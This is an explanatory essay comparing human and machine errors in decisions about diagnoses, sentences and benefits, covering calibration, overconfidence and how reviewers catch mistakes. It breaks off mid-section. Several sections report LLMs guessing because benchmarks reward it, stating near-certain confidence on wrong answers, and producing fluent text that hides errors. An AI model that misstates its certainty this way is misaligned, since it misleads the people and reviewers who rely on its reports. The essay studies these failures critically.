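# Human error and machine error in high-stakes decisions: confidence, detectability and correlation

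## What counts as an error, and what decides the harm it does

A high-stakes decision is one in which a wrong answer can damage somebody's health or take away their liberty or income, such as a cancer diagnosis, a prison sentence or a ruling on a disability benefit. People have always got some of these decisions wrong, and computers now make or draft many of them. The usual way to compare the two is by error rate, the share of decisions that turn out wrong. The error rate matters, but it doesn't capture everything that affects the harm. A doctor who feels certain of a wrong diagnosis is probably less likely to ask a colleague about it than one who feels unsure. A supervisor may spot one kind of mistake immediately and miss another every time. A faulty process that repeats the same mistake a hundred times is also a different problem from a hundred mistakes with separate causes.

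The comparison covers three kinds of machine. A fixed-rule program applies rules written in advance, such as refusing a claim if savings exceed the limit. A trained classifier sorts cases into categories using a statistical pattern learned from labelled examples. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, is trained on text and produces answers word by word. Much confusion comes from claims about "AI errors" that are true of only one of these.

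### Errors, and the answers they depart from

The psychologist James Reason, whose work is used in safety teaching in medicine and aviation, defined an error in 1990 as a planned sequence of mental or physical activity that fails to achieve its intended outcome, when the failure is not due to chance. The University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* still teaches that wording. In a later chapter, *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason acknowledges that no definition is universally accepted, though most people agree that an error is some kind of deviation.

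Reason's account of error depends on intention, which software that decides benefits claims doesn't have. A definition that fits both people and machines has to refer to answers instead. An error is then a decision that differs from the ground truth, meaning the correct answer for that case, where somebody can establish one. This definition leaves out some slips that Reason's account includes, such as when a doctor opens the wrong patient's scan but happens to reach the right diagnosis.

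Errors also have a direction and a spread. Bias is error in a consistent direction; noise is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise*, a book they wrote with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, picture two teams of shooters. One team's shots all land low and to the left, which is bias. The other's land all over the target, which is noise. For numerical judgements the two add up in a simple way:

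$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

where noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. If every judge sentences two years too long, the mean squared error is 4. If the judges are right on average but their sentences have a standard deviation of two years, it is also 4. Noise on that scale is realistic: Sibony and Sunstein describe a study in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5. Nobody can find it by looking at one judgement, as Kahneman says in The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on Noise*; it takes a set. But measuring it doesn't require knowing the right answer.

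That is an advantage, because ground truth is often less certain than the term suggests. In dermatology, even histopathology, the examination of tissue that doctors treat as the gold standard, reaches only moderate agreement, according to *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025). Rikhye et al. (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, sorted skin cases from two collections by how far a panel of dermatologists agreed on them. The panel disagreed completely on 41% of the cases in one collection and 35% in the other. On those cases in the first collection, the AI system and the dermatologists scored about the same (63% and 62%), but the comparison means little because there was no agreed answer. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) describes a similar problem with bone marrow,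 where trained pathologists classify cells differently enough to matter clinically. A score of 94% against majority-vote labels is informative, but it doesn't mean that the output matches the patient's condition 94% of the time.

One remedy is to keep the disagreement in the label. Suppose two of three pathologists call a sample malignant. A majority vote records "malignant", and a classifier scores best by giving a probability of 100%. If the label is 2/3 instead, the best answer is 67%, and an answer of 100% has a squared error of (1 − 0.67)², about 0.11. Another remedy is to stop claiming to measure accuracy and instead compare how well the machine agrees with experts with how well the experts agree with each other. Noise can also establish a minimum amount of error. If two caseworkers reach opposite decisions on identical facts under a rule that allows only one answer, we know at least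 one of them is wrong, even if we don't know the right answer.

Ground truth can also be definite but take years to emerge. A missed tumour may become apparent after three years, and an appeal court may overturn a conviction after ten. It is sensible to score such decisions provisionally against a second opinion, then score them again once the outcome is known, leaving out cases too recent to have one. It also helps to judge separately whether the answer was right and whether it was reasonable on the evidence available at the time. For some decisions, the truth is never known. When a judge refuses bail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have returned to court. If a claimant doesn't appeal a wrongful refusal, an error count based on successful appeals will miss it.

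### How people go wrong

Reason classifies errors by whether the plan or its execution failed. Slips and lapses are failures to carry out a sound plan. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, which is a failure of action. A nurse who forgets a dose and gives it late has made a lapse, which is a failure of memory. Mistakes are failures of the plan itself. In a rule-based mistake, the person applies a bad rule, or a good one in the wrong situation, like a GP in a flu epidemic who misses that a feverish child has meningitis. In a knowledge-based mistake, the person lacks the knowledge the situation requires. For example, a junior doctor doesn't adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney disease because he doesn't know he should.

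Mistakes are "much harder to detect than slips", according to Reason, whom the Flight Safety Foundation quotes. A person who makes a mistake does exactly what he meant to do, so nothing looks out of place to whoever checks the work. Even after somebody questions the plan, colleagues can go on arguing about whether it was wrong.

Human errors are also less random than they feel. According to Reason's chapter, when attention, memory or information runs short, people fall back on whatever response is frequent and familiar in that setting. About 40% of absent-minded slips are habits that intrude where they don't belong. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker, and a low railway bridge sheared off the top deck, killing six people. Fatigue is neither necessary nor sufficient for an error, but it makes one more likely. Reason (2000),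 in *Human error*, lists it with time pressure, understaffing and inexperience as conditions that organisations create and individuals are then blamed for.

Human errors, like machine errors, can have a common cause, which is a single fault that produces many errors. Reason argues that people do not err independently, because the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people. British railway studies found that a small number of signals accounted for a very large share of the cases in which trains passed a signal at danger, which points to badly placed signals more than to careless drivers. Similarly, a hundred caseworkers who use the same misleading form may well all make the same mistake.

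### How machines go wrong

A fixed-rule program doesn't tire and applies its rule the same way every time, so problems arise when the rule is wrong. The legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), argued that programmers inevitably alter established rules when they turn them into code, in ways that the public and the courts cannot review. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) describes how programmers embedded erroneous rules in public benefits systems, more often through mistake or inattention than by design, and how those systems cut or ended people's benefits without explanation.

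Suppose the law exempts the first $200 of monthly earnings and the code omits that provision. The program then gets the calculation wrong for every claimant with earnings, and only for them. In Reason's terms, the original error is a person's rule-based mistake, which the program repeats for each of these claimants. Sibony and Sunstein call algorithms noise-free because the same inputs should give the same outputs. That is true of this program, so all of its error is bias.

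A classifier goes wrong when cases differ from its training examples. Unless a designer adds an option to abstain, it assigns one of its existing labels even to a case that resembles nothing in the training data. Rikhye et al. sorted skin cases from two collections. On cases where the panel was unanimous, which were presumably easy, the AI system had the right diagnosis among its top three in 82% of cases in one collection and 72% in the other. Dermatologists scored 92% and 95% respectively, so the second collection was evidently no harder for people. Rikhye et al. link such gaps to differences in the mix of skin conditions between clinical settings. The error ranges around the two AI figures just overlap, though, so the true drop could be much smaller than ten points.

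The characteristic error of an LLM is a plausible falsehood, or "hallucination". In an early example cited in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), a group of lawyers were fined $5,000 after submitting legal research containing invented cases that they believed were genuine. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such errors to two stages of development. In the first, a model learns to predict text. Some false statements look statistically just like facts, such as a wrong birthday for an obscure person, where any date reads equally well, so a model that produces fluent text will produce some of them. In the second, developers optimise the model for test scores. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, while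 admitting ignorance earns zero, so optimising for the score produces a model that guesses.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds two explanations to this one. The first is that developers tune models on human ratings, and raters prefer answers that agree with them. The second is a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no LLM can be free of hallucination across all inputs, though the proof doesn't establish how often hallucinations occur on the questions that a hospital or a benefits office actually asks. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that fluent language and citations strongly shape how people evaluate LLM output and can mask factual errors.

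### The claim that machine mistakes are a different kind of thing

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that AI mistakes do not follow the patterns of human ones, which is the thesis to be tested here. They write that societies have spent millennia building safeguards around common human mistakes. Casinos rotate their dealers because dealers make mistakes if they do the same task for too long. Hospital staff write on the limb before an operation and count the instruments after it. Double-entry bookkeeping and appellate courts are also safeguards of this kind. These safeguards depend on knowing roughly when and where people make mistakes.

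Schneier and Sanders argue that AI mistakes differ from human ones in their "weirdness", not their frequency or severity. In their account, people err at the edges of their knowledge, so one calculus mistake makes another likely. People also err more when tired or distracted, and someone who is bad at calculus will often admit it. LLM errors, by contrast, occur at seemingly random points across all topics, and the model sounds as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

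This claim is mainly about LLMs and fits a fixed-rule program badly. Such a program doesn't tire or express doubt, but its errors are concentrated in exactly the cases that the bad rule affects. "Clustering" also has two easily confused meanings. Schneier and Sanders mean clustering by topic, within the knowledge of one person or model. Errors can also cluster across cases, when many people receive the same wrong answer from the same fault. An LLM's mistakes could be scattered over every subject, and an office that used it for everything could still give thousands of applicants in similar circumstances the same wrong decision.

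Schneier and Sanders themselves list ways in which LLMs err like people. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, just as it can change a voter's answer to a poll, and some models lose track of the middle of a long document. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reports that LLMs' errors on its reasoning tasks fell into much the same categories as people's, although order effects were weaker and less consistent. The strong version of the thesis, that human and machine errors have little in common, therefore looks doubtful, but the narrower claims about confidence and about what reviewers catch are harder to dismiss.

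### From errors to harm

The kind of error does not by itself fix the damage. Switching on the kettle instead of the toaster causes mild embarrassment, as Reason's chapter observes, while a wrong control movement at Chernobyl formed part of the chain of events that destroyed a reactor. What happens between the error and the person it affects matters at least as much. A simple formula separates the parts:

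$$\text{expected harm} = N \times e \times (1 - c) \times h$$

N is the number of cases and e is the error rate. The catch rate, c, is the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer notices and corrects. A surviving error is a wrong decision that passes review and takes effect, and h is the average harm each one does. Reviewers, alarms and appeals all contribute to c. James Reason compares such defences to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, shutting and moving. Harm gets through when the holes in several slices line up.

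Confidence has no symbol in the formula because it works mostly through c, by determining who checks and who acts. An unsure caseworker asks a supervisor, and an agency can send every case with a low machine confidence score to a person. A claimant who receives a firm refusal may never appeal, and a reviewer may accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong (automation bias). How well confidence directs checking to the right cases depends on calibration, meaning how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers given at that confidence that are right.

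Clustering changes how the harm arrives, but not the average harm if h stays the same. For example, one system might get about 100 cases wrong in every batch of 10,000, while another gets every case right in 99 batches and every case wrong in the hundredth. Both average 100 errors per batch. An appeals office can staff for the first system's steady errors. The second system's errors come 10,000 at once, which probably raises h because each claimant waits behind thousands of others for a correction. However, 10,000 identical errors are hard to overlook, and a single repair to the system stops them all.

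Benefit decisions are a convenient and realistic running example. Ho, Martin and colleagues report that understaffed US state agencies are already experimenting with AI for benefits administration, and that one agency claims its system "taught itself" the state's eligibility rules and cleared a massive backlog in a month. Suppose, with figures invented to keep the arithmetic easy, that an agency has 10,000 decisions to make. It can divide them among 100 caseworkers, who err in 2% of cases, or give them all to one system, which errs in 1%. The caseworkers would make 200 errors and the system would make 100.

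On error rate alone, the system is better. Suppose reviewers catch a share $c_p$ of the caseworkers' errors and $c_m$ of the system's. Then 200(1 − $c_p$) caseworker errors and 100(1 − $c_m$) system errors remain. If every error does equal harm, the system is worse only when its errors are more than twice as likely to escape review as the caseworkers' errors. This requires reviewers to catch more than half of the caseworkers' errors, because if they catch exactly half, 100 remain, which is as many as the system makes before review. Later sections add catch rates and clustering to these numbers.

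## How well confidence tracks correctness in people and in machines

If every wrong decision came with a low confidence score, the benefits agency in the running example could send those cases to a supervisor and let the rest through. How close people and machines come to this depends on their calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and accuracy, and their discrimination, which is the degree to which confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. A person or machine can be perfectly calibrated and have no discrimination, so each property needs its own measure.

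### Scoring confidence

Kalai and colleagues borrow an illustration of calibration from the statistician A. P. Dawid. On the days when a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability the forecaster gives.

The simplest measure of failure is overconfidence, which is average confidence minus the share of answers that are right. A caseworker who is 90% sure on average and right 80% of the time is overconfident by ten points. But gaps in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose she makes 100 decisions. She is 90% sure of 50 of them and gets 40 right (80%), and she is 60% sure of the other 50 and gets 35 right (70%). Her average confidence is 75% and so is her accuracy, so her overconfidence is zero, even though both of the figures she gave were off by ten points. The expected calibration error (ECE)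 avoids this problem by sorting answers into bins by confidence and averaging the size of the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Each of her two bins holds half the answers and has a gap of 0.10, so her ECE is 0.10. The result depends somewhat on where the borders between bins lie.

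The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score is the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. A wrong answer scores 0.95², or about 0.90, at 95% confidence and 0.36 at 60%. A right answer scores 0.0025 at 95% and 0.16 at 60%. People get the best expected score by stating their actual chance of being right. Someone with a 70% chance who states 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she claims 95% instead, her expected score rises to about 0.27.

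Confidence scores can have a perfect ECE and still be useless. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, point out that a decider who gives its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero, even though its right and wrong answers all get the same score. In the running example, the system errs in 100 of 10,000 cases. If it states 99% every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but a supervisor can't use the scores to find the 100 errors. Suppose a second system also makes 100 errors, but states 100% on 9,800 cases, all of them right, and 50% on the remaining 200, half of them wrong. It is also perfectly calibrated, and the supervisor can find every error by checking those 200 cases.

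The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for the system that always states 99% and above 0.99 for the other system. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. A decider who is right with frequency p and always states confidence p scores p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 for the system that always states 99%. The more informative system scores 0.005.

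### How people do

People are overconfident on hard questions and tend to be underconfident on easy ones. In 1977 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described this pattern, which became known as the hard-easy effect (summarised in Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*).

Michael and colleagues prefer the explanation that confidence responds only partly to difficulty, though some psychologists also give a role to motives such as vanity. Suppose a person's accuracy falls from 95% on an easy test to 55% on a hard one, while her confidence falls only from 85% to 70%. She is then ten percentage points underconfident on the easy test and fifteen points overconfident on the hard one, whatever her opinion of herself. This explanation could apply equally well to software. It also means that no single figure can describe how overconfident somebody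 is, because overconfidence depends on how hard the questions are.

In the medical evidence, confidence also responds only weakly to difficulty. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, participants judged seven cases and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. On the easiest case, 70% were right and average confidence was 7.2. On the hardest, 35% were right and average confidence was 6.3. Accuracy halved while confidence fell by about an eighth. Average confidence was lowest on a different case, which 54% got right. The ratings aren't probabilities, so they don't measure overconfidence, but they would have been a poor guide to which case needed a second look.

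In *Using clinical cases with diagnostic errors and malpractice claims*, three groups of trainee general practitioners (GPs) and their supervisors gave their confidence as a percentage. On average, they were about 55% confident in their most probable diagnosis. The groups' average scores for that diagnosis, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.39, 0.47 and 0.41. If we read these scores as the share of right answers, the doctors were overconfident by roughly 8 to 16 percentage points. More confident doctors did not score significantly better. The correlations between confidence and score ranged from 0.13 to 0.42, but each group had only 19 to 39 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

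Another experiment, *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, found that differences in average confidence between internal medicine residents accounted for only about 3% of the variation in their average accuracy, so a hospital can't identify its better diagnosticians by asking how confident they are. There is some evidence that individual residents were still more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, because they rated the cases they got right as less complex. But they wanted to consult another resource in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that was not statistically significant.

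People can be well calibrated, and weather forecasters are the usual example. Their working conditions probably explain much of it. A forecaster gives a probability of rain every day and finds out the next day whether it rained. A caseworker who wrongly refuses a claim may never hear about the mistake, and she probably never wrote down how sure she was.

### How machines do

A fixed-rule program usually just applies its rule and issues the result, so it has no confidence to measure. A trained classifier typically produces a probability for each label, and earlier research that Michael and colleagues cite found that modern neural networks are often more confident than they are accurate. Most recent work concerns LLMs, which can state a confidence figure in text when asked.

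Michael and colleagues tested 11 LLMs released between 2024 and mid-2025 on six sets of questions, including science trivia, logic problems from a law school admission test and passages with comprehension questions. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The hard-easy effect appeared again, with the models underconfident on the easier sets, science trivia and reading comprehension, and overconfident on the logic problems, where they averaged 59% accuracy.

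Logic problems differ from trivia in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also built a test in which only the difficulty changes. They gave each model a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, and asked it to guess the age at death and then state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true probability for any guess. For the one-year range, the models' stated probability averaged 34%, while the true probability was under 10%. For the 20-year range, the stated probability averaged 81%, while the true probability was 92%.

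The models differed much more in confidence than in skill. The highest possible score on this test was 57%. Five "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, averaged 54%, and six ordinary chat models averaged 53%. The reasoning models' average confidence was also 54%, but the chat models' was 67%. The extreme case was Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, whose overconfidence rose by almost exactly one point for every point of added difficulty. This happens when a model's stated confidence stays the same as questions get harder. The overconfidence of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, rose by only a twentieth of a point per point of difficulty.

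The reasoning itself may not explain the improvement, because some of the chat models were also older and much smaller. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, varied reasoning effort within the same models and found no consistent gain in calibration. They asked 11 LLMs to estimate statistics on health, personality and jobs, and to give a range that had a 95% chance of containing the true value. The ranges contained it between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and the setting. Larger models did better.

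That is the closest thing here to a clinical test of LLMs, though not very close, because it concerns populations rather than patients. The health results are still worrying because the models' median estimate on questions from a US national health survey was 18%, when the median true figure was 40%. A narrow range around an estimate that low will usually miss the true figure.

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares LLMs directly with a human being. It tested 15 LLM configurations (13 separate models, since GPT-5 appears at three levels of reasoning effort) on 200 questions with four options each. Some questions were spatial puzzles or calculations. Others asked for an exact word from a well-known book, or for a fact that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guesses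 every answer and states 25% confidence can expect a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored best, at 0.103. Five of the 15 configurations did worse than the guesser's expected score, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

One volunteer answered the same questions, with internet access and a minute for each, and scored 0.105. That is about level with the best models, although the volunteer knew less. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 83% of the time. The paper reports that the volunteer was right 70.5% of the time, although the volunteer's four category scores average only 66%. If each had given their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question, the formula a(1 − a), where a is accuracy, gives scores of about 0.14 for Gemini and at least 0.21 for the volunteer. So the volunteer gained far more than Gemini did from being less sure of the answers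 that turned out wrong. However, this is only one person, and it is easy to recognize that you are guessing on a question as obscure as one about a kiosk in Madrid.

### Confidence that hardly varies

An average gap of nine points, like the one Michael and colleagues found, would be manageable if it were the same everywhere, because a user could subtract it. Results are harder to deal with when a model gives nearly the same high confidence score to everything.

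Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six leading models on 41 questions about a set of invented financial documents, asking each question three times. In the easier version, each model received only the documents that contained the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers, averaging 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. Claude Fable 5 was much better calibrated. It gave 97 answers at 90% confidence or above, averaging 94.5%, and 94.8% of those were right. It was overconfident in the 80% to 89% range, where only 13 of 20 answers were right. Across Sánchez's four confidence bands, the expected calibration error (ECE) is about 0.16 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.05 for Fable 5.

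These figures probably overstate the problem, because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers over formatting, such as how a date was written. In the harder version, where the models had to search the full set of documents, 72% of the six models' wrong answers had a confidence of 80 or more. Under a provisional rescoring, that share fell to about 50%. Sánchez, of the company Toryx, reports both figures and warns against quoting either without its scoring method. Even at the lower figure, a reviewer who checked only answers with confidence below 80 would miss about half the errors.

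*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three consumer chatbots on 60 problems in Indian contract law, asking for a verdict and a confidence score from 1 to 10 on each. Meta AI got 19 wrong and rated every one of those answers at 9 or 10. Perplexity rated 9 of its 14 wrong answers that highly, and ChatGPT 4 of its 7. In one case Perplexity invented a seven-day period for fixing a breach, where the statute requires 30 days' written notice.

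John and colleagues don't report how confident the chatbots were when they were right, but Meta AI's average for correct answers can't have been more than about 9.2, because it averaged 9.1 over all 60 answers and at least 9 over its errors. A lawyer would have learned almost nothing from these scores about which verdicts to check. The chatbots may have expressed little doubt partly because they were each told to act as the equivalent of a Supreme Court judge and to provide a definitive verdict.

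Poor calibration can also accompany useful discrimination. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to state its chance for each. They dropped 13 problems that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. For the other 87, the average stated chance was 62%, but the model solved nine, about 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time.

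The ranking was still informative, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it assigned at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time would do well to start at the top of the list but ignore the stated probabilities. Stating 10% for every problem would have lowered the Brier score to about 0.09, but the problems would no longer have been ranked.

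The study's design inflates the 51-point gap. Anybody who estimates their chances on hundreds of problems will be too optimistic about some and too pessimistic about others, and the problems they rate above 50% will include more of the overestimates. The task was also to predict success on unsolved problems rather than to rate an answer already given. Khaitan and colleagues didn't ask any mathematicians to make the same predictions, and they remark that mathematicians also spend years on problems with no end in sight.

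### Internal probability, stated number and tone

"The model was confident" can refer to at least three things. The first is an internal probability. An LLM produces text in small units (tokens) and calculates a probability for each possible next token, so in a multiple-choice test, the probability it assigns to the letter C is a measure of its confidence in C. The second is a number, such as "90%", that the model writes when asked how confident it is. The third is tone, which is how sure the wording sounds to a reader when nobody has asked for a number.

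Internal probabilities can be unreliable measures of confidence, even though they come straight from the model's calculation. In a free-text answer, they measure how likely a particular wording is, not how likely the answer is to be correct. A model might divide its probability between "not eligible" and "does not qualify", so neither figure would be the probability that the claimant should be refused. If a model writes out an argument that ends "therefore C", the probability of C as the next answer is close to 100%, however bad the argument was. Michael and colleagues compared internal probabilities with stated numbers for three of their models and found similar calibration, with the stated numbers slightly better calibrated and usually a little lower. They caution that the problem with written reasoning affects this comparison.

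Stated confidence numbers have the advantage that anyone can ask for one, but they show signs of imitating people, who tend to round to multiples of five. In the life-expectancy test, 91% of the chat models' stated figures were multiples of five, compared with 61% of the reasoning models'. Fewer than 1% of the internal probabilities were multiples of five.

Most readers have only the tone of a statement to tell them how confident it is. *Sensitivity for multimorbidity* cites an experiment in which 121 people translated expressions of probability into numbers. The resulting values were 0.96 for "certain", 0.68 for "probable" and 0.51 for "possible". A draft letter that says a claimant is not eligible, with no qualifying word, presumably reads as close to certain, even though the system might have stated 60% if asked.

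Schneier and Sanders claim that LLMs sound as confident when wrong as when right. This claim is about tone, so tests of the numerical confidence that models state don't settle it. If anything, these tests tend to remove evidence about tone. Michael and colleagues, for example, excluded 54 responses in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe", because they had no rule for scoring them. Sánchez describes an exchange in which Fable 5 gave accurate tables alongside three unsupported claims about his study, with no obvious difference in tone. He doesn't use this single incident to estimate how often such cases occur.

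### What training does to confidence

Kalai and colleagues argue that an LLM should be fairly well calibrated after its first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. If a model consistently gave too much probability to some class of statements, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, so training that works properly should already have done it. They support this with charts from GPT-4's developer, OpenAI, showing that the model's internal probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after the first stage and less so after reinforcement learning, in which developers adjust a model to earn higher scores or ratings.

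A calibrated model still makes mistakes, just as it rains on some of the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain. Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate for facts such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The later stage is where the incentive to guess comes in. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests for LLMs and found that nine mark answers simply as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know". If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

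$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper's text gives 2, which doesn't match its own formula.) A model with an 80% chance of being right can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70% the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, and it should abstain. Some exams for people have used penalties of this kind, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

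This argument about incentives doesn't show how much of the overconfidence in today's models comes from grading. Some more direct evidence indicates that training with rewards raises stated confidence. Lee (2026) reports in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* that a 2026 study by Xie and colleagues found that models trained to imitate example answers tend towards calibrated confidence, while those trained to maximise a reward become overconfident. Michael and colleagues suggest a possible cause, which is that training will teach a confident manner if the people who rate answers prefer it.

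Rewards could in principle teach calibration instead. Wang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They used an existing method that gives a point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier penalty, the squared gap between confidence and outcome. The ECE fell, but the AUROC didn't rise. The model had shifted its usual high confidence scores towards its average accuracy without learning to separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

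Wang and colleagues' explanation is that rewarding a model for accurate confidence can reinforce only the confidence levels it already states. In the three small models they examined, fewer than 5% of answers had a stated confidence below 50%, even among the wrong ones. A model that almost never states 30% confidence is almost never rewarded for stating it when it is correct. After reward training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39% lower on the harder of two maths tests than on the easier one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower. Both calibration and discrimination improved when they fine-tuned the model on examples spread evenly across the confidence range before starting the reward training.

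Training with rewards does not always seem to make models overconfident. Developers generally train reasoning models with rewards for right answers, and these models were the better calibrated in the test by Michael and colleagues. The effect probably depends on what earns the reward and on the range of confidence a model expresses beforehand.

### Are machines more overconfident than people?

Lee showed six LLMs three handwritten exam answers and asked them to match each answer to its author. The authors were aged 17, 28 and 45. The task was deliberately misleading because the 17-year-old's answer was the most formal. Three texts are too few to show much about the models' general skill, but the same models appear in other tests, so their confidence can be compared across tasks.

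| Decider and task | Average stated confidence | Share right | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPs and trainees, clinical cases | 55% | 39–47% (average score) | *Using clinical cases with diagnostic errors and malpractice claims* |
| 11 LLMs, six sets of questions | 88% | 79% | Michael and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, financial documents | 98.5% | 83% | Sánchez |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, matching authors | 64% | 63% | Lee |
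| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, open conjectures | 62% | 10% | Khaitan and colleagues |
| Claude Fable 5, financial documents | 92% | 89% | Sánchez |
| Claude Fable 5, matching authors | 67% | 94% | Lee |
| DeepSeek V4, matching authors | 88% | 23% | Lee |

GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated on one task and 16 points overconfident on another, and the Ultra version was 51 points overconfident on a third. Fable 5 ranged from slightly overconfident to 27 points underconfident. The gap for the doctors falls well inside this spread. Difficulty can't fully explain the differences, since GPT-5.6 Sol was more overconfident on the task that was easier for it. It may have mattered more whether the task was obviously uncertain, like guessing a stranger's age, or not, like reading a figure from a document. Except for the single volunteer, the people in these studies did not answer the same questions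 as the models.

The evidence supports a narrower claim that some LLMs, on some tasks, give wrong answers with confidence at or near the top of the scale and hardly ever use the middle of it. The doctors' confidence was also a weak guide to their accuracy, but they stated about 55%, and a colleague who hears "55%" knows to check. The Brier penalty for a wrong answer is 0.30 at 55% confidence and 0.96 at 98%. Good average calibration doesn't solve the problem, because Lee found that confidence was unrelated or inversely related to correctness for five of her six models. Those five must include at least one of GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, whose results are the strongest evidence in the table against overconfidence.

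For the benefits agency, then, a published calibration figure is a poor substitute for its own records of the confidence its system stated and whether its answers were right. With such records, the agency could correct a consistent bias. Hobor and colleagues did this with the ranges that had contained the true value less than half the time. They used 30% of the questions to work out how much to widen the ranges, then applied the same factor to the rest, which brought most of them close to the intended 95%. The same approach could lower GPT-5.6 Sol's 98% to a more accurate 83%. But if nearly every answer has the same stated confidence, rescaling won't show which 21 of the 123 were wrong.

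## How reviewers catch a wrong decision, and why some machine errors get past them

When confidence scores can't tell the benefits agency which decisions to check, a person has to read the decisions and look for the errors. Something makes the reviewer suspicious, she looks for evidence, she interprets what she finds, and she corrects the decision. An error gets through if any of these steps fails, so the catch rate is a product:

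$$c = p_{\text{suspect}} \times p_{\text{find}} \times p_{\text{interpret}} \times p_{\text{correct}}$$

Each p is the chance that the reviewer succeeds at that step, counting only the errors that reach it. A reviewer who succeeds 88% of the time at every step catches about 60% of errors. If her chance of becoming suspicious drops to 15% and the other steps stay at 88%, she catches about 10%. A careful reviewer can therefore have a very low catch rate when the errors don't look like errors.

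### What makes a reviewer suspicious

A supervisor in a benefits office can't recalculate every claim, so she checks some more closely than others. She expects mistakes on a claim with self-employed income and a foreign pension, and skims one with a single bank account. She also looks for signs of haste, such as crossed-out sums or a missing date. Both habits make sense for human work, because caseworkers who can handle a complicated claim can usually handle a simple one, and caseworkers who rush tend to leave such signs.

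A 2024 study in *Nature* by Lexin Zhou and colleagues gave reasons to doubt that a task's difficulty is a good guide to whether an LLM will get it wrong. They tested several families of models on tasks such as addition and anagrams, graded by how hard people find them. The models did better on the easier tasks. But even the larger and more heavily tuned models had no range of easy tasks in which they made either no errors or only errors that people could spot. These models also declined fewer questions than earlier ones, and more often gave a plausible wrong answer instead.

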